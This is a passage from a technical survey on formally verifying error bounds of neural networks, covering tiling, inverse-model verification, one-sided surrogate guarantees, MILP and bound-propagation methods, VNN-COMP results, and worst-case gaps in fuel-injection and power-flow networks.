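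Yang and Rinard therefore also tried adaptive tiling, which starts with tiles of 0.2 and splits only those that fail or take too long. With the 99% values in the table as the permitted errors, it verified 99.7% of the state space in about 9 hours. Uniform tiles of 0.05 took 45.5 hours to verify the same share.

A second experiment used LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. A network had to tell whether a sign was a square, a triangle or a circle. The sensor's noise was Gaussian and therefore unbounded, so Yang and Rinard widened each box by five standard deviations. This covers more than 99.9% of the measurements from any state, but makes the guarantee probabilistic. With 21,600 tiles per shape, they verified 98.6% of the state space, including every state in which the sign was a triangle. In some of the failed tiles, the misclassified inputs didn't look like the sign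 and came from the extra space in the boxes. In others, the inputs did look like the sign, which pointed to a real weakness in the network.

The boxes can also help detect inputs that the proof does not cover. Yang and Rinard know of no practical test for whether an image is exactly feasible, but it is easy to check whether it lies in one of the boxes. They tested this check on 500 feasible images, 500 corrupted ones and 500 from a different road with a double centreline. It accepted all the feasible images and rejected all the others.

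Tiler's guarantee depends on the observation process, and real roads are harder to model than a few painted lines. The number of tiles also grows rapidly with the number of quantities in the state. Later work has mostly tried to make the observation process more realistic:

- *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a decoder, a network that turns a description of a scene into an image, to check a network that estimates the distance to a lane marking. The proof covers the images that the decoder can generate, which may differ from those of a real camera.
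- Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, compute limits on every pixel over a continuous range of camera positions and angles. Their method handles scenes reconstructed from photographs, with more than 750,000 coloured blobs.
- Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, derive the observation process from the known shape of a flat object, such as a traffic sign. Their error bound requires the object to be fully visible and the number of wrong pixels to stay within a limit. They exclude viewpoints that are far apart but produce the same image.

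For each new image, *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) discards the camera positions and angles that could not have produced it. It returns a set guaranteed to contain the true position and angle, provided the image noise stays within a specified limit. The size of this set shows how uncertain the estimate is for that image.

### Verifying inverse models

It is often easy to calculate what a sensor would measure in a given state but hard to work backwards from a measurement to the state. A network trained to work backwards is called an inverse model. *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (Sidrane, Katz and colleagues, 2022) bounds the error of such networks without tiling the state space.

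They first replace each curved function in the measurement model with upper and lower limits made of straight segments. For x² between 1 and 15, for example, five segments below the curve and four above it keep the gap to within 2% of the function's range. The region between the limits, called an over-approximation, contains every true measurement and some that could not occur. They then combine the measurement model and the network into a single optimisation problem, a mixed-integer linear program, to find the largest difference between the true state and the network's estimate. Since the program considers every real case and some impossible ones, its answer can be too high but not too low.

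Unlike Tiler's subtraction, this calculation keeps each state linked to the network's estimate of that state. The bound for a perfect network would therefore be close to zero if the limits on the measurement model were tight and the sensor noise were small.

Sidrane and colleagues first tested the method on a robot that estimates its position in a room from its distances to two beacons. The estimate could be off by at most 3.95 feet in one direction and 3.96 feet in the other. These bounds assume that the noise in each distance stays within three standard deviations, which is true of both distances 99.46% of the time.

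Sidrane and colleagues then verified an aircraft fuel gauge. Its network estimates fuel mass from nine pressure and three acceleration readings, while the aircraft's roll and pitch and the outside air pressure vary. The height of the fuel at each sensor came from tables based on a computer model of the tank, which they treated as correct. The tables split the problem into 7,488 cells, and the whole calculation took about an hour and a half on 148 processor cores. The worst error was about 15%, and most cells had a bound between 5% and 10%.

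Sidrane and colleagues ran the worst cases through the original measurement model to see how much the over-approximation had inflated these bounds. The errors were nearly as large as the bounds, so the over-approximation had added little. But with 12 noisy readings, the three-standard-deviation limit covers only 96.81% of cases. The bound does not apply to the other 3.19%, which is a considerable share for an instrument that pilots rely on throughout a flight.

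### When only one direction is dangerous

An aircraft that overestimates its braking distance may abandon a landing it could have made safely, but one that underestimates it may run off the end of the runway. Ducoffe (2022), in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, describes work at Airbus on this problem. The approved physical models need too much memory and computing time to run on board, so engineers replace them with a surrogate, a smaller model that imitates the original. The guarantee they want is one-sided:

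for every x in P, g(x) ≥ f(x).

A surrogate could satisfy this by always predicting an enormous distance, so it must also stay reasonably close to the reference.

If an engineer has proved how far a model can underestimate, adding that amount to every output gives a one-sided guarantee. The car-following model underestimates the shortfall by at most 2 metres, so g + 2 never underestimates it. But the model was exact over eight ninths of the triangle, where g + 2 overestimates by 2 metres. The average error rises from 0.074 to 1.93 metres.

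Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, build the guarantee into the network. They assume the reference is monotonic, meaning it never decreases when an input increases, and they make the network monotonic by allowing only non-negative weights.

For example, the stopping distance v²/10 from the previous section is at most 62.5 metres between 20 and 25 metres per second. If the network outputs at least 62.5 at 20 metres per second, it must also do so at every higher speed, so it never underestimates in this interval. However, it overestimates by at least 22.5 metres at 20 metres per second, where the true distance is 40. An interval from 20 to 21 would reduce this minimum to 4.1 metres. With several inputs, the method uses boxes instead of intervals and splits them more finely where the reference changes quickly. In the worst case, the number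 of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Under the monotonicity assumption, labelled examples alone are also enough to prove a guarantee. The correct answer at any input is at most the label of any example that is at least as large in every coordinate. Adding a matching lower bound would give an interval that always contains the correct answer.

Gauffriau and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft simulation with six inputs, using 150,000 labelled points:

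| Network | Root mean square error | Test points not underestimated | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
| Ordinary training on labels raised by 300 | 302.6 | 100% | No |
| Monotonic, uniform grid | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |
| Monotonic, adaptive boxes | 445.7 | Not reported | Yes |

Overestimating everywhere made the error nearly a hundred times larger, though Gauffriau and colleagues considered the results acceptable for their application. Most of this increase comes from overestimating at all, since the network trained on raised labels came with no proof and was still almost as inaccurate as the monotonic one on the uniform grid.

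Ducoffe also describes a method that does not require the network to be monotonic. It divides the input region into boxes and bounds the difference between the surrogate and the reference in each box. The reference must still be monotonic or have a detailed table, so that its values are bounded inside each box.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

A weaker guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the reference. Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta propose it in *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* (2020), which counts a surrogate as safe if it rarely underestimates the reference on inputs drawn at random from a chosen distribution. They compare the surrogate with the reference on separate calibration inputs and add the largest underestimate they find to every output. Because they choose this shift after seeing the data, the usual statistical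 bounds do not apply, so they prove a bound that holds for all possible shifts at once.

The braking-distance test used 181,000 calibration inputs. Before the shift, surrogates trained with two standard losses underestimated on more than half of the test inputs, with mean squared errors of 5.3 and 5.7. After the shift, the best result was a mean squared error of 94, from a loss that took the coming shift into account. The guaranteed probability of an underestimate was at most 4 in 10,000, with a one-in-a-billion risk that an unlucky calibration set had made this limit invalid.

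*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (2022) uses a ReLU network as a surrogate for a driving system's safety score and estimates the largest gap between the two from samples. A verifier then analyses the network, and subtracting the estimated gap from the network's output gives a probable lower limit on the real score.

A probabilistic guarantee depends on the distribution of inputs, and Ducoffe warns that the choice of input region affects what the guaranteed probability means. Suppose the car-following inputs are spread evenly over the full rectangle of gaps and speeds. A surrogate could underestimate whenever the gap was below 1 metre and the closing speed above 29.5 metres per second, and still meet the limit of 4 in 10,000, because these inputs fill only 1/6,000 of the rectangle. If the samples came only from the critical region, such a fault would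 count for more, but these inputs would still fill only about 1/1,800 of that region.

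## How is the worst case inside the region computed?

A verifier can prove an error bound by finding the largest error in the critical region or by showing that the error never exceeds some limit. The main methods check the model's linear pieces one by one, solve the whole problem with an optimisation solver, or quickly compute limits on the error and refine them where they are too loose.

### Checking each linear piece

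The car-following model changes slope along the lines s = 0 and s = 40, where s = 2v − d. The line s = 0 is an edge of the critical triangle, so only s = 40 divides the triangle. The error is affine on each of the two pieces, so it is largest at a corner of each piece.

| Part of the triangle | Corners (d, v) | Error at each corner (m) |
|---|---|---|
| s ≤ 40 | (0, 0), (0, 20), (20, 30), (60, 30) | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
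| s ≥ 40 | (0, 20), (0, 30), (20, 30) | 0, 2, 0 |

The worst error is therefore exactly 2 metres.

Checking every corner is impractical when there are many inputs, because a box with 30 inputs has more than a billion corners. For each piece, a verifier instead solves a linear program (LP), which maximises a linear formula subject to linear constraints. LP solvers find the best corner without checking them all. For the piece with s ≥ 40, the LP maximises f − g = 0.1(2v − d − 40) subject to the three constraints that define the triangle and the extra constraint 2v − d ≥ 40. A second LP maximises g − f under the same constraints to find the largest overestimate.

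The verifier finds the pieces by working through the network one unit at a time. A unit is ambiguous if it is on for some inputs in the current set and off for others, in which case the verifier splits the set in two along the boundary. If the constraints for an on/off pattern contradict each other, no input can produce that pattern, and the verifier discards it. In the example, the first unit cannot be off while the second is on, since this would require both s ≤ 0 and s ≥ 40. Ladner and colleagues list two competition tools, nnenum and NNV, that enumerate pieces this way using star sets.

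Enumeration is difficult because there can be so many pieces. The first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 units, and 50 hyperplanes can cut a five-dimensional input space into as many as 2,369,936 pieces. Each of the next five layers can cut those pieces again. Only pieces that overlap the critical region need to be checked, so enumeration works best for small networks and small regions.

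### Encoding the problem as one optimisation

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) covers all the pieces at once. It is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and these variables can encode whether each ReLU unit is on or off.

In the triangle s is never negative, so the unit max(0, s) always equals s and needs no switch. The other unit, h = max(0, s − 40), does need one. Since s − 40 runs from −40 to 20, the following constraints define h:

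- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ s − 40
- h ≤ 20z
- h ≤ s − 40 + 40(1 − z)
- z is 0 or 1

If z = 1, the upper limits on h become 20 and s − 40. Since h ≥ s − 40 as well, h must equal s − 40, which is possible only when s is at least 40. If z = 0, the upper limits become 0 and s, so h must be 0, which is possible only when s is at most 40. In both cases h equals max(0, s − 40). The solver then maximises the error, 0.1h, over the triangle.

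Solvers begin by letting z take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary LP. This relaxation cannot lower the maximum, so its answer is a valid upper limit. Here it gives 2 metres immediately, but only because the limits on s − 40 are tight. If we used −100 and 100, which are also correct, the solver could set z to 0.6 and h to 60, giving an upper limit of 6 metres. It would then have to try z = 0 and z = 1 separately. The error is 0 in the first case and at most 2 metres in the second, so the upper limit would fall to 2 metres.

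While it runs, the solver keeps track of the largest error it has found at an actual input and the upper limit it has proved. The difference between them is the gap. Suppose the solver had tested only the point (10, 30), where the error is 1 metre, and had proved an upper limit of 6 metres when its time ran out. The worst error would then lie between 1 and 6 metres, and only the 6 metres would be a valid error bound, although a loose one. Solvers commonly stop when the gap is very small but not zero, so a safety claim should always quote the upper limit.

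Each ambiguous unit adds a switch, and k switches have 2^k possible settings. The solver usually rules out most of these without trying them, but it can still fail on large networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses MILP only for smaller networks and takes the limits on each unit from bound propagation.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. In its simplest form, interval arithmetic, it calculates a lowest and highest value for each unit from the ranges of the units before it. Over the triangle, this gives:

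1. s lies between 0 and 60, and so does max(0, s).
2. s − 40 lies between −40 and 20, so h lies between 0 and 20.
3. g = max(0, s) − 0.1h lies between 0 − 2 = −2 and 60 − 0 = 60.
4. f lies between 0 and 60.

Based on these ranges alone, the error could be up to 62 metres, with f at 60 and g at −2. No input produces this combination, because s would have to be 60 in f and in h but 0 in the first unit of g.

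The remedy is to keep each limit as a linear formula in the inputs and substitute numbers only at the end. Throughout the triangle, f equals s and g equals s − 0.1h, so the s terms cancel, leaving f − g = 0.1h.

For h, the verifier needs one line below max(0, z) and one above it. If z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph, with formula u(z − l)/(u − l). With l = −40 and u = 20, this gives h ≤ s/3, so the error is at most s/30, which is at most 2 metres. The lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1. The α in α,β-CROWN stands for these slopes, which the tool adjusts to make the final bound as tight as possible.

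This bound is exact because the upper line meets the true graph at s = 60, where the error is greatest. Elsewhere the line is loose, and at s = 40 it allows an error of 1.33 metres although the model is correct there. In deep networks this looseness accumulates from layer to layer. But the calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can bound many regions at once.

### Branch and bound

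When the limits are too loose, the verifier can split the problem into parts and bound each one separately. It drops a part once the bound holds there and splits the others again. This procedure is called branch and bound, and MILP solvers apply the same idea to their switches.

A split can divide the range of an input, for example into closing speeds below and above 15 metres per second, or the states of a unit into on and off. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. In an image with thousands of pixels, halving the range of one pixel hardly changes the bounds, so tools usually split units instead. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for the weights used to add these on/off conditions to the bound calculation.

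Results from the 2026 competition indicate how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting, solved 1,551 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164.

Most of these tools return yes or no for a given ε. To find the smallest error bound that a tool can prove, an engineer can run it with different values of ε, halving the uncertain range each time. Starting from 62 metres, 13 runs narrow the range to less than a centimetre.

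### Tightening bounds with linear constraints

Most tools propagate bounds over a box, because the extreme values of a linear formula are easy to calculate there, with each input at one end of its range. The smallest box around the car-following triangle has d from 0 to 60 and v from 0 to 30. Half of this box lies outside the critical region. Over the whole box, s runs from −60 to 60, so the unit max(0, s), which appears in both f and g, becomes ambiguous. A verifier that treats the two copies as unrelated units can prove no error bound below 31 metres, even with the best slopes.

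Splitting on the copy in f does not solve the problem by itself. In the half where this copy is on, s is at least 0, so the copy in g must be on too. But verifiers often calculate the limits on inner units only once, at the start, because recalculating them for every part is slow. With the old limits of −60 and 60 for the copy in g, the proved bound is still 30 metres.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses linear constraints to update these limits with little computation. The constraints come mainly from splits and bound propagation, but those from other sources also work, so the critical region's inequalities could be used too. In the example, s ≥ 0 fixes both copies as on, and the bound falls to 2 metres.

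Their faster method, relaxed clipping, shrinks the box. For example, in the part of the region where s = 2v − d is at least 40, d can be at most 20 because v is at most 30, and v must be at least 20 because d is at least 0. The new box has a ninth of the original area. The verifier can then recalculate all the limits on inner units from formulas it has already stored. For one network with about 6,000 units in its inner layers, this took 0.3 seconds per part, compared with 10 seconds for a full new pass.

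Complete clipping is slower but more precise, because it applies the constraint directly to each unit. Suppose a larger network also had a unit whose pre-activation was d − v + 5. In the shrunken box this can reach 20 − 20 + 5 = 5, so the unit might be on. But 2v − d − 40 is never negative in this part, so adding it gives an upper limit:

d − v + 5 ≤ (d − v + 5) + (2v − d − 40) = v − 35 ≤ −5.

The unit is therefore always off. In general, the method multiplies the constraint by a number β ≥ 0 before adding it, and chooses the β that gives the tightest limit. The best β is either 0 or a value that makes some input's coefficient zero, so the method has few candidates to check. With several constraints, it adjusts one β at a time. Zhou and colleagues report that one round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while a commercial LP solver took 2.47 seconds to reach similar accuracy.

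They added both methods to the verifier α,β-CROWN and counted the parts the verifier had to examine on three sets of competition problems. The first set concerns the stability of a simulated drone. Another, nn4sys, contains networks that manage databases and video streams.

| Problem set | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 142.3 million parts, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
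| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million parts, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million parts, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always left the fewest parts, 96% fewer in the drone problems. But on nn4sys, the extra work on each part took more time than it saved, nearly doubling the running time. Its greater precision helped most on very hard problems. In one drone problem with a larger region, complete clipping finished in 29 hours, while neither the original tool nor relaxed clipping finished within three days.

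The gains were smaller for image classifiers, where the tool splits units instead of inputs. On the CIFAR-100 set, clipping raised the number of proofs from 119 to 126, out of at most 168 possible.

### Cutting along oblique hyperplanes

Splitting one input at a time can fail even on a tiny network. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives the example x + max(0, y − x), with x and y both between 0 and 1. This network outputs the larger of x and y, so its output never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic proves only that the output is at most 2, and linear formulas lower that bound to 1.5.

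Cutting along x or y never closes the remaining gap. In a small square of side p in the corner where x and y are both near 1, the ReLU unit is still ambiguous, and the linear formulas give an upper limit of 1 + p/2, which is above 1 however small the square becomes. A single cut along the diagonal y = x closes the gap, because the output is y on one side and x on the other.

Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, chooses its cuts to resolve a particular ambiguous unit. For units deep in a network, the verifier has only a lower and an upper formula for the pre-activation, so DCut divides the region into up to three parts. The unit must be on where the lower formula is at least 0 and off where the upper formula is at most 0, but it remains ambiguous in between. Within each part, DCut changes the coordinates so that the cut lies along an axis and ordinary bound propagation can continue. It also keeps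 the limits from earlier passes, and combining them often gives tighter limits.

On the ACAS Xu problems, DCut needed fewer parts than ReluVal, an older tool that splits one input at a time, in 93.53% of cases. In one case, it proved the property with 64 verified parts, compared with 33,000 for ReluVal. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of cases, because it must solve LPs to find the limits of each new part. ReluVal is also far from the fastest current tool, so the comparison shows that oblique cuts can reduce the number of parts, but not whether they would speed up the best verifiers.

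### What makes the problem hard

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known method always finds one, or proves that none exists, in time polynomial in the network's size.

The worst case is hard to compute because ReLU networks can represent 3-SAT problems. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three conditions with "or". The network uses 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or not c", the unit max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more units per variable can rule out values between 0 and 1, since x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only at the two ends of that range. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

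Individual problems can still be easy. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all.

In practice, the number of ambiguous units in the critical region matters more than the total number of units, because a unit that is always on or always off there is a linear formula. The competition's ReluSplitter problems demonstrate this with networks rewritten to compute the same function with more ambiguous units. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of these problems, and the next best tool solved 35%. A year later, the two leading tools solved every problem in a new, smaller set.

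Computing time also depends on how close ε is to the true worst error. In the car-following example, subtracting the ranges of f and g strip by strip proves a bound of 2.09 metres with 600 strips, but a bound of 2.009 metres takes 6,000. An engineer who can accept a slightly larger bound may get a proof much sooner.

### What current verifiers can solve

The annual competition is the best guide to what the tools can do. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that α,β-CROWN won the main track by solving 2,575 of its 2,699 questions, or 95%. In 2026 the main track grew from 16 problem sets to 24, and the same tool solved 94% of the questions, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182.

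Verification tools now solve the oldest problems much faster. Reluplex took about 110 hours to check the first ACAS Xu property, while PyRAT, which placed third overall in 2026, took less than three seconds for each of the 45 networks.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the other sets. The questions are not identical in the two years, so small changes in the results mean little.

| Problem set | Parameters in each network | Inputs | Questions | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
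|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| nn4sys | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 100% | 100% |
| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Image classification (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
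| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 95.6% | 80.0% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% | 61.5% |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGG-16, where some regions vary only one pixel. It did much worse on vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller, which contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Difficulty also depends on which questions are chosen. The transformer set excludes images that a simple method could verify and images with easily found counterexamples. On the traffic-sign set, tools found counterexamples but proved no property in either year.

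Two of the sets, taxiing and nn4sys, contain error bounds. Nine tools solved all 60 taxiing problems in 2026. Some nn4sys networks predict where a record is stored in a database, and the verifier must show that the prediction error stays within given limits. Only α,β-CROWN solved the whole nn4sys set. These results suggest that error bounds are achievable for networks with few inputs and a simple reference function.

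A high score also doesn't establish that a tool's proofs are sound, because the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT received full marks because no tool produced a counterexample. In 2025 NNV reported 190 proofs on the CIFAR-100 set. When Kaulen and colleagues rescored the results with a small allowance for rounding errors in the counterexamples, 19 of these claims counted as wrong.

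The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It solved 3,108 questions in the main track, and the organisers judged none of its answers incorrect.

### When the bound fails

With a permitted error of 1 metre, the car-following model fails at d = 0 and v = 30. An engineer can check this counterexample by running the model on that input and comparing the output with the reference, without trusting the verifier.

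Most tools look for counterexamples before they attempt a proof. They typically start from random inputs and adjust them step by step to increase the violation. Such searches find most failures quickly. In 2026, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples with a basic search of this kind, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. But on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, SuperSimple found none and α,β-CROWN found 45, so a failed search is weak evidence that a bound holds.

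Rounding can make a counterexample unreliable too. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another. Since 2026, a tool still gets full points for a counterexample whose output misses the violation by at most 0.0001, but that counterexample no longer overturns another tool's proof.

A counterexample identifies only one bad input, but an engineer may want to know where the bound holds. Piece enumeration can determine this exactly. On each piece the error is affine, so the inputs that violate the bound form a smaller polyhedron, described by adding one row to the piece's constraints. NNV can construct the complete set of counterexamples for a network this way. CORA, another competitor, encloses the unsafe inputs in a set that it shrinks step by step, and every input outside that set is safe.

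Bound propagation also proves part of the region safe when it fails on the whole. Over the triangle it gave an error of at most s/30, which is within 1 metre wherever s is at most 30. Clip-and-Verify removes such a verified part and continues with the rest. In the example, three passes are enough:

| Pass | Values of s still open | Proved limit on the error (m) | Safe up to | Share of the triangle verified |
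|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 60 | s/30 | s = 30 | 75% |
| 2 | 30 to 60 | (s − 30)/15 | s = 45 | 93.75% |
| 3 | 45 to 60 | 0.1(s − 40) | s = 50 | 97.2% |

The limits tighten because each pass covers a narrower range of s. By the third pass, both units are always on and the limit equals the true error, so every remaining input violates the 1-metre bound. In a larger network, the safe part may consist of a huge number of small polyhedra, and a verifier may have to stop with some inputs still undecided. Here the result is simple enough for the engineer to claim an error bound of 1 metre where s is at most 50 and 2 metres in the rest of the triangle.

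## How far apart are the errors found by testing and the errors proved possible?

A model's worst error is at least as large as any error found by testing and no larger than a proved bound. In the car-following example, the true worst error in the critical triangle is 2 metres. The largest error among 1,000 random points from the triangle would typically be about 1.84 metres, which is about 0.16 metres too low. Subtracting ranges over strips of width 1 gave a bound of 2.9 metres, which is 0.9 metres too high.

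The gap is often far wider for trained networks. Researchers have measured it for a fuel sensor in car engines and for networks that plan electricity generation.

### A fuel-injection sensor

A virtual sensor is software that estimates a quantity from other measurements. In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, Eric Wong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch trained one to estimate how much fuel an engine injects. Its inputs are a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another, all scaled from 0 to 1. The network has only one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units because it must fit on an engine controller. Wong and colleagues trained it on 20,000 data points and tested it on 1,000.

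Based on the noise they had observed, they assumed that each reading in the series could be off by up to 1% and the single reading by up to 0.1%. These limits define a small box around each test point. They then calculated the relative error, which is the error divided by the true quantity, in five ways:

- on the recorded readings
- under random noise, averaged over 1,000 draws
- under noise chosen by a ten-step search that tries to increase the error
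- under the worst possible noise, computed exactly as a MILP
- as a quicker but looser upper limit, called the dual bound

The table gives the averages over the test points.

| Training method | Recorded readings | Random noise | Search | Exact worst case | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.61% | 8.76% | 43.88% | 45.63% | 50.09% |
| Standard with noisy examples added | 6.79% | 7.86% | 33.38% | 35.07% | 40.29% |
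| Robust | 10.78% | 10.89% | 16.40% | 16.51% | 16.84% |
| Robust for large quantities only | 6.53% | 8.21% | 34.26% | 35.55% | 38.78% |

For the standard network, the dual bound is about 43 percentage points above the ordinary test error. The search found real errors that account for 37 of those points, and the exact calculation found errors that account for nearly 2 more. Only the remaining 4.5 points come from looseness in the bound.

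Random noise raised the error by only 2 points because independent errors tend to cancel. Suppose a model adds up 100 readings, each off by at most 0.01. If every reading is off by 0.01 in the same direction, the total is off by 1. If the errors are independent and random, the total is typically off by about 0.06, and 1,000 draws will rarely include one off by more than 0.25. Wong and colleagues accept that a real engine may never produce the worst possible noise. But a faulty sensor can shift many readings in the same direction, so independent random noise is not a safe model of every fault.

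Robust training penalises the largest error that the dual bound allows around each training point. It cut the exact worst-case error by almost two thirds, and the dual bound was then only 0.33 points above that exact value. But it also raised the error on recorded readings from 6.61% to 10.78%.

Accuracy matters most for large injections, so Wong and colleagues also trained a network with the penalty applied only where the true quantity was between 0.6 and 1.0. In that range its test error was 3%, close to the standard network's, and its guaranteed limit was 10.69% instead of the 17.78% mentioned in the first section. Where the true quantity was below 0.2, however, its exact worst-case error averaged 107%, partly because relative error divides by a small number.

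These guarantees are narrower than an error bound over a critical region. The exact calculation covers every noisy version of each test point, but no inputs outside those 1,000 boxes. The published percentages are also averages, so an individual test point can have a worst-case error well above 10.69% even if its true quantity is in the targeted range. Because the true quantity defines that range, an engine controller, which receives only the sensor readings, cannot determine for certain whether an input belongs to it.

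### Planning electricity generation

Power-flow studies come closer to the guarantee defined in the first section, because they search a whole polytope of inputs. Grid operators regularly solve the optimal power flow problem, which is to find how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading the generators or lines. A neural network can learn to predict the answer from the demand at each point of the grid. It runs much faster than an optimisation solver, but a bad prediction could overload equipment.

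Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, computed worst cases for DC optimal power flow, a simplified version of the problem in which all the equations are linear. Their method accepts any polytope of demands. In the experiments, each demand could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum.

The experiments covered power grids with 9 to 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. Each neural network had three hidden layers of 50 units. The data for each grid were exact solutions to the problem for 100,000 sampled sets of demands, with 80,000 used for training and the rest for testing. On the test set, the mean error was below 1% of each generator's operating range.

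The table shows how far the predictions fell outside a generator's limits, averaged over five networks per grid. The test column gives the largest violation in each test sample, averaged over the samples.

| Buses | Demands (inputs) | Test average (MW) | Largest in all samples (MW) | Computed worst case (MW) | Worst case ÷ largest sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
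| 30 | 21 | 0.00 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 39 | 21 | 0.71 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 5.2 |
| 57 | 42 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 5.6 |
| 118 | 99 | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 6.7 |
| 162 | 113 | 9.11 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 6.9 |
| 300 | 199 | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 7.7 |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst violation was nearly a quarter of its maximum total demand. The gap was even wider for that grid's power lines, where the computed worst case was 32.7 times the largest violation in the samples.

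Whether a prediction exceeds a generator's limit can be checked from the output alone. Venzke and colleagues also measured error against a reference function by computing the greatest distance between the predicted and optimal output of any generator, as a share of that generator's range. On the 57-bus grid, the largest distance in the samples was 0.5%, but the worst case was 18.6%. On the 118-bus grid, the largest sampled distance was 35% and the worst case was 265.7%. For the two largest grids, the solver did not finish within three hours. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, later found a more compact formulation of a related problem, computing the worst-case excess cost, that is substantially faster to solve on large grids.

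Many of the worst violations occurred at a single generator, whose output is set to balance supply and demand rather than predicted by the network. If a network predicted 10 MW too little for each of 18 generators, the balancing generator would have to supply an extra 180 MW.

Venzke and colleagues ran the solver until its upper bound matched the error at an actual input, so a loose bound does not explain the gap in these results. However, the error they found may not be the exact worst case. If a ReLU unit was always on or always off in the 100,000 samples, they fixed it in that state, which removed more than half of the binary variables from the MILP. Their constraints then exclude any input that would put a fixed unit in its other state. The violations they found are real, but larger ones could exist among the excluded inputs.

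### Why sampling misses the worst inputs

Venzke and colleagues found the worst inputs at the boundary of the demand region. Random samples rarely reach the extreme parts of that boundary when there are many inputs. Suppose a grid has 99 demands with the same maximum, each drawn independently between 60% and 100% of that maximum. High and low values largely cancel, so among 100,000 samples the total demand will almost certainly stay between 74% and 86% of its maximum. At the region's 2^99 corners, every demand is at one end of its range, and the total can be as low as 60% or as high as 100%.

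Venzke and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the samples evenly along each demand's range. Every demand therefore takes high and low values somewhere in the data, but the dangerous combinations may never occur. In their results, the ratio of the worst-case violation to the largest sampled violation rises from 1.1 with three demands to 7.7 with 199. The grids also differ in other ways, so the number of demands may not be the only cause.

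They then shrank the region without changing the networks. When each demand could vary only between 68% and 92%, every worst-case measure on the three grids they examined fell below 20% of its original value. They therefore recommend training a network on a larger region than the one where it will be used. The operator would need another method for demands outside the reduced range.

### Training against physical violations

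Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, tried to reduce the worst case by adding a penalty to the training loss for predictions that broke the problem's physical and economic rules. The penalty also applied at 50,000 inputs for which they had not calculated the correct answer. They used three hidden layers of 20 units and the same 60% to 100% range of demand.

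| Buses | Worst generator violation, standard (MW) | With added rules (MW) | Worst line violation, standard (MW) | With added rules (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 365 | 133 | 146 | 54 |
| 118 | 572 | 209 | 252 | 95 |
| 162 | 1,725 | 696 | 1,224 | 475 |

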